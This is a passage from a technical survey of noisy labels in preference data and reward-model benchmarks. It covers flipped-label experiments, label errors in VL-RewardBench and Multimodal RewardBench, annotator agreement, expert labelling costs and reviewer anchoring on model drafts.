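| 40% | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| 50% | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| 80% | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| 100% | 71.0 | 54.7 |

When half of the answers in the answer key were wrong, training still produced about half of the usual gain on screenshots and four fifths of it on pet breeds. Random errors are a mild test, however, because a response seldom matches a random wrong box, so most of the altered screenshot questions teach the model nothing. If the key instead contained the mistake the model makes most often, training would reward that mistake.

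Real errors in preference pairs have done clearer harm. In *DT2IT-MRM*, uncleaned public pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy over all three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. These pairs also differ in style and subject, so wrong labels may explain only part of the drop.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, changed the loss instead of the data. They made rejected responses by hiding the image or the question from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of these responses were acceptable anyway, since a model that can't see a brown bear may still guess that it is brown. To limit the harm, they replaced −log σ in DPO with

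(1 − σ^q) / q

where σ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded order and q lies between 0 and 1. Near q = 0 this is ordinary DPO. At q = 1 the penalty can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's penalty is 4.6 when the model gives the recorded order a probability of 1%. Labels that the model strongly disagrees with therefore count for less. That helps when the label is wrong, but it also weakens a correct label that contradicts a confident misreading.

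Going back to plain DPO raised the share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench from 25.7% to 29.0% and lowered a score for resisting assumptions based on text alone from 44.0 to 32.2. The results were less consistent when the training data included only one kind of rejected response, and plain DPO then did better on some measures.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares subsets that each contain a quarter of the VisualPRM training data. In this data, a step is labelled correct if even one continuation from it succeeds, so steps with very few successes are often mislabelled. One subset was weighted towards solutions with low success rates, and another towards solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps. The two had similar shares of steps labelled incorrect (12.6% and 11.0%), but the mixed subset had a higher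 average success rate per step (72% against 60%) and produced the better reward model. Training on a tenth of the data, selected for mixture and reliability, matched training on all 565,000 solutions.

Their analysis also suggests why wrong labels do harm even on easy steps. If a step is 99% certain to be correct, clean labels barely change the model being trained any further. In their simplified model, flipping a tenth of the labels makes the average squared update on such a step about eleven times larger, and nearly all of the increase is noise.

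Labelling errors that follow a pattern sometimes do less harm than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), vision-language models compared images from simulated control tasks, and an agent learned from their preferences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs in one task, yet the agent still learned. When the same share of labels was flipped at random, the agent failed completely. Qwen's errors were probably mostly on pairs where the two images were almost equally good, so the clear cases were still labelled correctly.

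An independent source of correct feedback also helps a model learn despite wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports a robot-learning test in which labels that were less than 50% accurate steered the robot away from its goal. The robot still learned the task when every label was reversed, because it also received a true reward for success. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no second source of feedback like this.

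### Text-only experiments

Researchers have varied the share of flipped preference labels more systematically on text. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a model trained with DPO on dialogue beat its starting version in 85.4% of comparisons with no added flips, 80.4% when 20% of labels were flipped and 69.8% when 40% were. On summaries the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%, where 50% would mean no improvement. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, won 81.6% of comparisons on dialogue and 82.9% on summaries.

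The true flip rates were higher because the original labels also contain errors. A random flip rate e corresponds to a factor of 1 − 2e, and these factors multiply when flips are combined. Adding 20% flips to a set that already has 20% therefore gives 1 − 2e = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or a total flip rate of 32%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment model gave the trained model's reviews an average score of 0.88 after DPO and 0.99 after robust DPO, which matched DPO with clean labels. The conditions were ideal, with random flips at a known rate and no near ties among the pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair. This loss consistently outperformed robust DPO.

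A reward model's accuracy can stay high even when wrong labels have damaged it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept their accuracy until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, though their confidence changed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the score gap as well as accuracy. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its average score gap halved at a flip rate of 16%. For a model with two billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. The formula above predicts halving at 19% for a pair with p = 0.9, so the results are in the expected range.

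Wu then used the reward models trained on flipped labels for Best-of-N with up to 64 responses. The benefit shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Even the model trained on pure noise gave its selected responses higher scores as N increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. Its scores also became more dependent on response length.

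It also mattered which pairs were mislabelled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Errors on close pairs were probably harmless in the control tasks, but Wu reversed every close pair in the group, which trains a model on the opposite of each fine distinction. If a labeller guesses on close pairs instead, the model learns nothing about them.

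Such damage can go unnoticed. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used text dataset, had a scoring bug that people discovered only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Results on wrong answer keys vary more. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a test in which the model's own most common wrong answer replaced the correct one, which is harsher than using random errors. Replacing up to 30% of answers this way made little difference in most settings. At higher rates, Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. A Llama model learned the wrong mathematics answers so readily that its training rewards looked the same at every error rate.

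In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that models trained with truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained with a clean answer key. Real annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Some earlier studies had found that training worked almost as well with entirely wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong data contained correct ones.

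### A reasoning set that lost 45% of its pairs

Some pairs give no basis for a preference, so their labels are neither right nor wrong. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) audited the preference data of Light-R1, a text-only mathematics project. After they removed repeated questions and pairs whose two final answers matched, 1,659 of the 3,000 pairs remained.

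Repeated questions give some problems, and any mistakes in their labels, extra weight. If the chosen and rejected responses are identical, as in some of the Light-R1 pairs, their terms in the DPO loss cancel and the pair only wastes computation. If the answers match but the reasoning differs, DPO still trains the model to favour the chosen solution over the rejected one. Unless someone has compared the reasoning, that preference is arbitrary or reflects a difference in style.

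The audit doesn't count the two faults separately or compare models trained before and after the cleaning, so how much the faults lower accuracy is unknown. But a short script can run both checks, and it would also work on questions with images.

To replace the lost pairs, the researchers had a small reasoning model answer 5,000 other questions and used 2,475 of its wrong solutions as rejected responses. These all come from one model, so its writing style could now reveal the label.

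### What a mislabelled benchmark measures

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. More generally, if a share e of the labels is wrong, a judge with true accuracy a, whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, has an expected score of (1 − e)a + e(1 − a), the same formula as for training. With 5% of labels wrong, a true difference of 10 points between two such judges shrinks to an expected nine.

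A judge that shares a benchmark's labelling mistakes can outrank a more accurate one. On a benchmark of 100 pairs with five wrong labels, a judge that makes the same five mistakes and three others is right about 92 pairs but scores 97%, while a perfect judge scores 95%.

The error rate of VL-RewardBench's labels is unknown, but Li and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators on 100 samples and found an average kappa of 0.70. If the two verdicts are equally common, that means 85% agreement, which two people would reach if each independently mislabelled about 8% of pairs. The final labels should contain fewer errors than this because the annotators discussed their disagreements, although mistakes that they all made would not have lowered the agreement.

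A reward model can also score higher on a benchmark because its training pairs share patterns with the benchmark's source. In *DT2IT-MRM*, a reward model trained on MM-RLHF pairs was close to chance on VL-RewardBench but scored 94.7% on the MM-RLHF project's own benchmark. A model trained on the same number of the paper's own pairs scored 77.1% on that benchmark. The MM-RLHF labels may well be correct. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, many of the chosen responses came from stronger models, so a reward model could do well on similar pairs by recognising those models' style.

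### GPT-4o and its own draft labels

The same concern applies to VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o wrote some of the solutions in the reasoning pairs and drafted the labels. It then scored 70.5% on those pairs, against 64.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a lead of about 20 of the 318 pairs. If reviewers accepted a wrong draft label, and GPT-4o repeated the error in the test while Gemini answered correctly, correcting the label would lower GPT-4o's total by one pair and raise Gemini's by one. Ten such labels, 3% of the pairs, would account for the whole lead.

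This is a reason for caution but does not prove bias. People checked the labels against the answer key, so a bad draft could go uncorrected mainly where both responses had the right answer. GPT-4o's verdicts also differed from nearly 30% of the final labels, so the labels do not simply copy them.

On the expert-annotated mathematics pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4o scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its lead on VL-RewardBench could therefore come from the labels, but also from the different questions or from chance. Separate scores for pairs where the answer key determines the better response and pairs where it doesn't would help distinguish these explanations.

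### How much 318 pairs can show

Chance alone could explain the lead. For a judge with accuracy a on n pairs, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

GPT-4o's 70.5% on 318 pairs has a margin of error of 5.0 points either way, or roughly 65% to 76%. Gemini's margin is 5.3 points. If the two results were independent, the margin on their difference would be 7.3 points, which is more than GPT-4o's 6.3-point lead.

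Both judges saw the same pairs, so a more sensitive test can compare them on the pairs that only one of them got right. The lead would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 104 such pairs. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 140. The published totals don't include the actual count, so they can't establish that the lead is significant.

The table shows the margins for *DT2IT-MRM*'s reward model on the benchmarks it used.

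| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | 79.3 | ±1.2 |
| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 1,247 | 83.5 | ±2.1 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 318 | 76.7 | ±4.6 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 89.4 | ±4.6 |

On the smallest benchmark, BaseReward's lead of 2.4 points over this model comes from four pairs.

Reducing the margin of error on GPT-4o's score for the reasoning pairs to two points would take about 2,000 pairs. At VL-RewardBench's yield of one pair for every ten questions, that would require nearly 20,000 questions. Making the benchmark larger with the same procedure would not reduce the share of wrong labels or the advantage of a judge that makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

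## Human checking compared with fully human annotation

More pairs would narrow the margin of error on a judge's score but wouldn't make the labels more accurate, which depends on who judged the responses and what they saw while judging. VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench are worth comparing because both include hard MMMU-Pro questions and mathematics problems with images. People reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts for VL-RewardBench, but for Multimodal RewardBench they judged the reasoning themselves.

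### Two procedures for similar questions

| | VL-RewardBench, reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | MMMU-Pro and MathVerse | MMMU-Pro and MathVista |
| People | Five graduate students, all authors | Subject experts paid $250 an hour |
| What they read | Both responses, with GPT-4o's assessment | Only the response with the right answer |
| What they decided | Which response is better | Whether the reasoning is sound |
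| Readers | Three reviewers, then two for a second check | Three per response |
| Pairs kept | 318 | 1,144 |

Yasunaga and colleagues recruited experts through Surge AI, an annotation company, and looked for specialists in mathematics and in each of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. For each pair, three experts judged whether the solution that matched the answer key was correct throughout. If a majority found a flaw, the team dropped the pair.

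"Fully human" therefore describes the judgement, not the whole dataset. Models wrote both responses, and the answer key determined which one could become the chosen response. In these two categories, the experts didn't compare responses. If they were shown the triangle solution that guesses at equal sides, they should reject it, which would remove the pair from the dataset. They would never have to decide whether the exterior-angle solution is better than the guess, as VL-RewardBench's reviewers must when both answers are right.

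Reading the reasoning also protects against errors in the answer key. If the key wrongly gave 30° for the triangle problem, the response with the misreading would be the candidate for the chosen response, but a competent expert would see that it puts the 110° in the wrong place. VL-RewardBench's reviewers relied on the key to decide which answers were right, so they were more likely to miss such an error.

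An expert's approval doesn't guarantee that a response's reasoning is sound. In one sample pair from the paper, the task is to rank three compounds by acidity. The chosen response reaches the keyed answer partly by arguing that two ester groups on the same carbon increase acidity less than two that are further apart. This is generally backwards, because two ester groups on one carbon can both stabilise the charge left when that carbon loses a hydrogen. The rejected response explains this correctly but picks the wrong option. The experts either overlooked the error or considered it minor, though one example can't establish how often this happens.

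### What the agreement figures mean

Li and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.70 for VL-RewardBench. If each annotator marks the first response as better half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and this kappa means 85% agreement, since (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If the annotators could also discard a pair, and all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and the same kappa would mean 80% agreement.

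Kappa between individual annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, which would correspond to 78% to 95% agreement if the two verdicts were equally common. Some of that range is due to chance, because with 100 samples, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. The samples came from the whole benchmark, so if they had the same mix of categories, only about 25 were reasoning pairs. Agreement on reasoning could therefore be considerably higher or lower.

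Yasunaga and colleagues measured how often all three annotators gave the same yes-or-no verdict on whether a response was correct. In early trials the rate was 0.61. Some annotators had marked responses down over details they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions and to describe visual, reasoning and knowledge errors separately. The rate then rose to 0.75.

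To compare this with kappa, consider what happens when the three don't all agree. Two of them still give the same verdict, so one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees. Agreement between any two annotators is therefore

0.75 + 0.25 / 3 = 0.83

which gives a kappa of 0.67 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. By this estimate, the paid annotators agreed about as often as the graduate students did. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the 0.75 covers captions and general questions as well as knowledge and mathematics.

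Having three annotators matters more than the small difference in agreement. If annotators make independent mistakes, a unanimity rate of 0.75 implies that each is wrong about 9% of the time and the majority only 2.4%. At the earlier rate of 0.61, the majority would be wrong 6.4% of the time. These estimates are optimistic because a fluent but faulty argument is likely to mislead several annotators.

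Asking less of annotators can also improve agreement, because people who ignore small faults have less to disagree about. The revised instructions still treat logical gaps in a mathematical solution as a major omission, so an expert who follows them should reject the solution that guesses the sides are equal.

### Pairs in which both answers are right

The later *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparisons that Yasunaga and colleagues left out. It has 1,000 reasoning pairs on questions about spatial relations, small details and multiple images. Models such as GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses, some of which include images made while working on the problem.

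Three annotators judged the reasoning in each response that had the right answer. A response could be the chosen one in a pair only if none of them found major errors. In 676 pairs, the rejected response has a wrong answer. In the other 324, it has the right answer, but all three annotators found major errors in its reasoning, so an answer key can't provide the labels for these pairs.

Requiring unanimity makes wrong labels rare. If each annotator were independently wrong 9% of the time, all three would make the same mistake on fewer than one response in 1,000. But requiring unanimity also removes borderline responses, so the benchmark tests judges on relatively clear cases.

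The table shows judges' accuracy, in percent, on pairs where both responses contain only text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Both answers right, one with faulty reasoning (112 pairs) | One answer wrong (238 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 56.5 |

GPT-4o's score of 55.8% on 112 pairs is not clearly better than guessing, because the margin of error is about nine points. This matters for VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o drafted the labels and the answer key was little help when both answers were right. Its drafts may have been better than this result suggests, since the older models' mistakes could have been easier to spot. Still, reviewers had good reason to distrust its drafts on pairs where both answers were right, and they had the least other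 evidence for judging those pairs.

Comparison with human labels also showed that AI judges can be biased towards responses with images. GPT-4o agreed with people at least 80% of the time when they preferred a response with images to a text-only one, but less than 19% of the time when they preferred the text-only response. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias but still chose the text-only response in 67% to 72% of the cases where people preferred it. A developer who used such a judge to draft labels would need people to check nearly every pair that mixes the two formats.

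### What expert judgement costs

The pay rate for Multimodal RewardBench allows a rough estimate of the cost of expert labels. The 630 knowledge pairs and 514 mathematics pairs remained after 40% of the samples were removed based on the experts' verdicts.

- Responses judged: 1,144 / 0.6 ≈ 1,900
- Individual judgements, at three per response: about 5,700
- Time, assuming five minutes per judgement: about 477 hours
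- Cost at $250 an hour: about $119,000, or $104 per retained pair

The five minutes is an assumption, not a figure from the paper. Each minute more or less changes the total by about $24,000. The estimate also leaves out the early trials and the cost of managing the work. At $104 a pair, a training set of 50,000 pairs would cost about $5.2 million, which explains why such experts have mostly labelled benchmarks.

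Drafting labels with a model may not save much reading. VL-RewardBench's reviewers spent about 65 seconds on each general or hallucination pair, but worked solutions probably take longer. Suppose again that each reading takes five minutes, and that one reviewer reads all 1,204 candidate pairs and another rereads the 318 retained. This would take 127 hours, or 24 minutes per retained pair, compared with 25 minutes for Multimodal RewardBench. The drafts save little because the reviewers discarded three quarters of the pairs. A script could reduce the reading by first removing pairs in which both answers are wrong.

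Ranking several responses at once is a better way to save time. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues had annotators rank responses from up to four models to each question about an image. A ranking of four without ties yields six pairs, so eight minutes of work comes to 80 seconds per pair. But the six labels aren't independent. If an annotator misreads a diagram and puts the worst response first, three of the six pairs are reversed.

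### Whether a visible draft sways the checker

A reviewer who sees GPT-4o's verdict before reading the solutions may judge them differently from one who doesn't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this effect with 410 crowdworkers. The workers assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing, to excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw a model's suggested themes as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

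People who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Language models also scored significantly higher when the researchers tested them against those labels. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew they came from AI, so a disclosure on the review screen is unlikely to prevent much of this effect.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers on the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may be because workers with suggestions also answered a question about how helpful they were. These workers generally felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions.

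The effect may be smaller for worked solutions with an answer key, because the experiment used only text and themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than the steps of a proof. The risk is greatest when both answers are right and the reviewer has to decide which reasoning is more complete, because that decision is also partly a matter of interpretation.

A simple calculation shows how drafts can distort a benchmark. Suppose the judge that writes the drafts is right on 75% of pairs, and a reviewer working alone is right on 90%. When shown the drafts, the reviewer accepts 40% of them without checking and judges the remaining pairs independently. The table gives the resulting percentages if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's.

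| | Labels made without drafts | Labels made with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 90 | 84 |
| Score of the judge that wrote the drafts | 70 | 82 |
| Score of another judge that is also 75% accurate | 70 | 67 |

Two equally good judges now appear to be 15 points apart. In practice, the gap on VL-RewardBench should be much smaller, because the answer key determines many of its labels regardless of the draft.

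Showing reviewers the model's draft judgement only after they have made their own avoids most of the problem. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text dataset about what a statement reveals about its speaker, annotators recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's. The model's judgements were still useful. In one case, the model identified that a speaker who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably vegetarian, which annotators had missed. A reviewer of worked solutions could likewise choose a response before reading the judge's assessment, then give a reason for any change. Keeping the reviewer's first and final choices would also let the developer measure how often the assessment changed the reviewer's mind.

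### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

If a developer can predict which labels are likely to be wrong, people need to read only those pairs. For the image-generation and image-editing parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues had nine models judge each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts per pair. They dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of its verdicts agreed, and people labelled the rest. Dropping easy pairs makes sense for a benchmark, but a developer building a training set could keep them with the models' label and pay people to label only the disputed ones.

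This approach misses the mistakes on which the judges agree, because people check only the disagreements. Suppose again that two gradings are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. They disagree on about 195 of 1,000 pairs. If people label those pairs with 92% accuracy, about 16 of their labels will be wrong, along with about 102 of the labels on which the gradings agreed. People then read only a fifth of the pairs, and the number of wrong labels falls from 200 with one grading alone to about 118, most of them on pairs that no person has seen.

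Some of those errors will involve faulty questions. One geometry question in MM-RLHF asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to find it. Two models tried anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of the wrong attempts first. The human annotators recognised that the question had no answer. In another case, the question asked about a detail that wasn't in the image, and several models invented one. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to show the value of human annotation, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. But if all the judges accept a faulty question, disagreement between them won't reveal the fault.

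A developer can measure the problem by also having people check a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. In the example above, about 13% of the agreed labels are wrong. Carefully checking a sample of 100 agreed labels would estimate that rate to within about seven percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 1% or 2%.

If there is an answer key, another option is to send people the pairs in which both answers are right. But if a model is right 89% of the time, both answers will be right in at least 79% of pairs of independent solutions, so people would have to read most of the set.

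Disputed pairs also need careful handling in a benchmark. For *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed a subset chosen mainly for disagreements between annotators and models. If an expert reviews only the pairs on which a model and the annotators disagree, every label that changes will move towards the model, so its measured accuracy can rise but not fall. Mistakes shared by the model and the annotators will remain. Reviewing a sample of the agreed labels helps here too.

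### Training on human labels and on model labels

MM-RLHF provides the most direct, though imperfect, comparison between human and model labels for training. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on the dataset's human-ranked responses. They also had the model write eight responses to each question and formed training pairs using scores from several reward models. Better reward models improved results slightly, but training on the human-ranked pairs worked far better.

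The responses differed as well as the labels. Stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote many of the human-ranked responses, so the smaller model could learn from better solutions than it would write itself. On some hard questions, all eight of its own responses were wrong, so no labeller could have picked a good one.

The comparison in *DT2IT-MRM* favoured GPT-5.2's labels over MM-RLHF's, but the two sets also had different questions and responses. A fair test would have people and a judge independently label the same pairs, and would then train the same model on each set of labels.

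Training on MM-RLHF's human labels did little to improve a judge's accuracy on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues built their reward model from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 20.1% for the original model to 50.5% for the reward model on hallucination pairs, but only from 57.1% to 57.6% on reasoning pairs, a gain of one or two pairs out of 318. This is probably because few of MM-RLHF's questions require hard reasoning, and labelling other material well can't make up for that.

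The dataset's annotations aren't purely human either. Annotators explained their rankings, but their comments were too short to train the reward model well, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them. On the project's own benchmark of 170 pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 75% without comments, 79% with the original comments and 85% with the expanded ones. Annotators also wrote some of the responses. When several responses were equally good, they planted errors to create a worse one, which can leave the same traces as errors planted by a model. When all were poor, they wrote a correct answer.

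*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of preference pairs from that of good example answers. Seven experts spent about a year preparing 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs, all text-only and based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions. In a blind test on 150 questions, assessors preferred the model trained on the example answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs gave a further lead of 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and ethics questions differ from geometry problems. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that expensive preference labels will improve a model.

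### Where human annotation goes wrong

People disagree even when they have a written standard. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students in computer science compare responses across text, images, audio and other formats, with a specific criterion for each comparison. The team discarded 23% of the examples because the annotators' criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the preferences conflicted.

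When disputed pairs are discarded, agreement on the remaining pairs overstates how often two people would agree on a new one. In the generation and editing parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, annotators agreed on 95.6% of the retained pairs, not counting ties. Hu and colleagues had already removed about half of the pairs that people labelled, including those with widely different ratings or no clear preference. The annotation company also had reviewers examine disagreements and correct some judgements, which could have raised agreement further.

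Attention is another limit. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in comprehension questions on which at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed, and workers still got 11.6% of them wrong. Long responses probably make such lapses more common. Sencar and colleagues showed their experts only three responses at a time because reading more was too demanding. A developer can easily test whether accuracy falls over a long session by mixing in pairs with known labels and comparing results from the first and last hours.

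Hiring more annotators doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. Three annotators who can't follow a chemistry problem may all prefer the better-written solution, and their agreement will look like evidence that it is correct. Letting them skip such pairs, as VL-RewardBench did, leaves gaps in specialist subjects. Multimodal RewardBench hired specialists for every subject, which accounts for much of its cost.

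Human labels also go out of date, because they apply to responses from particular models. Hu and colleagues found that several reward models trained on people's preferences among images from older generators did poorly on newer images. ImageReward was correct 54.0% of the time and PickScore 58.6%, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1% without such training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the age of the training data is one cause, though Qwen3-VL-32B is also a much larger and newer model.

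The same could happen with worked solutions. A reward model trained on solutions from models that often misread diagrams may be poor at finding a subtle gap in a newer model's long argument. Model-made labels go out of date in the same way, but a developer can regenerate them in days. Replacing even a tenth of the 1,144 expert-checked pairs in Multimodal RewardBench would cost about $12,000 at the rate estimated above.
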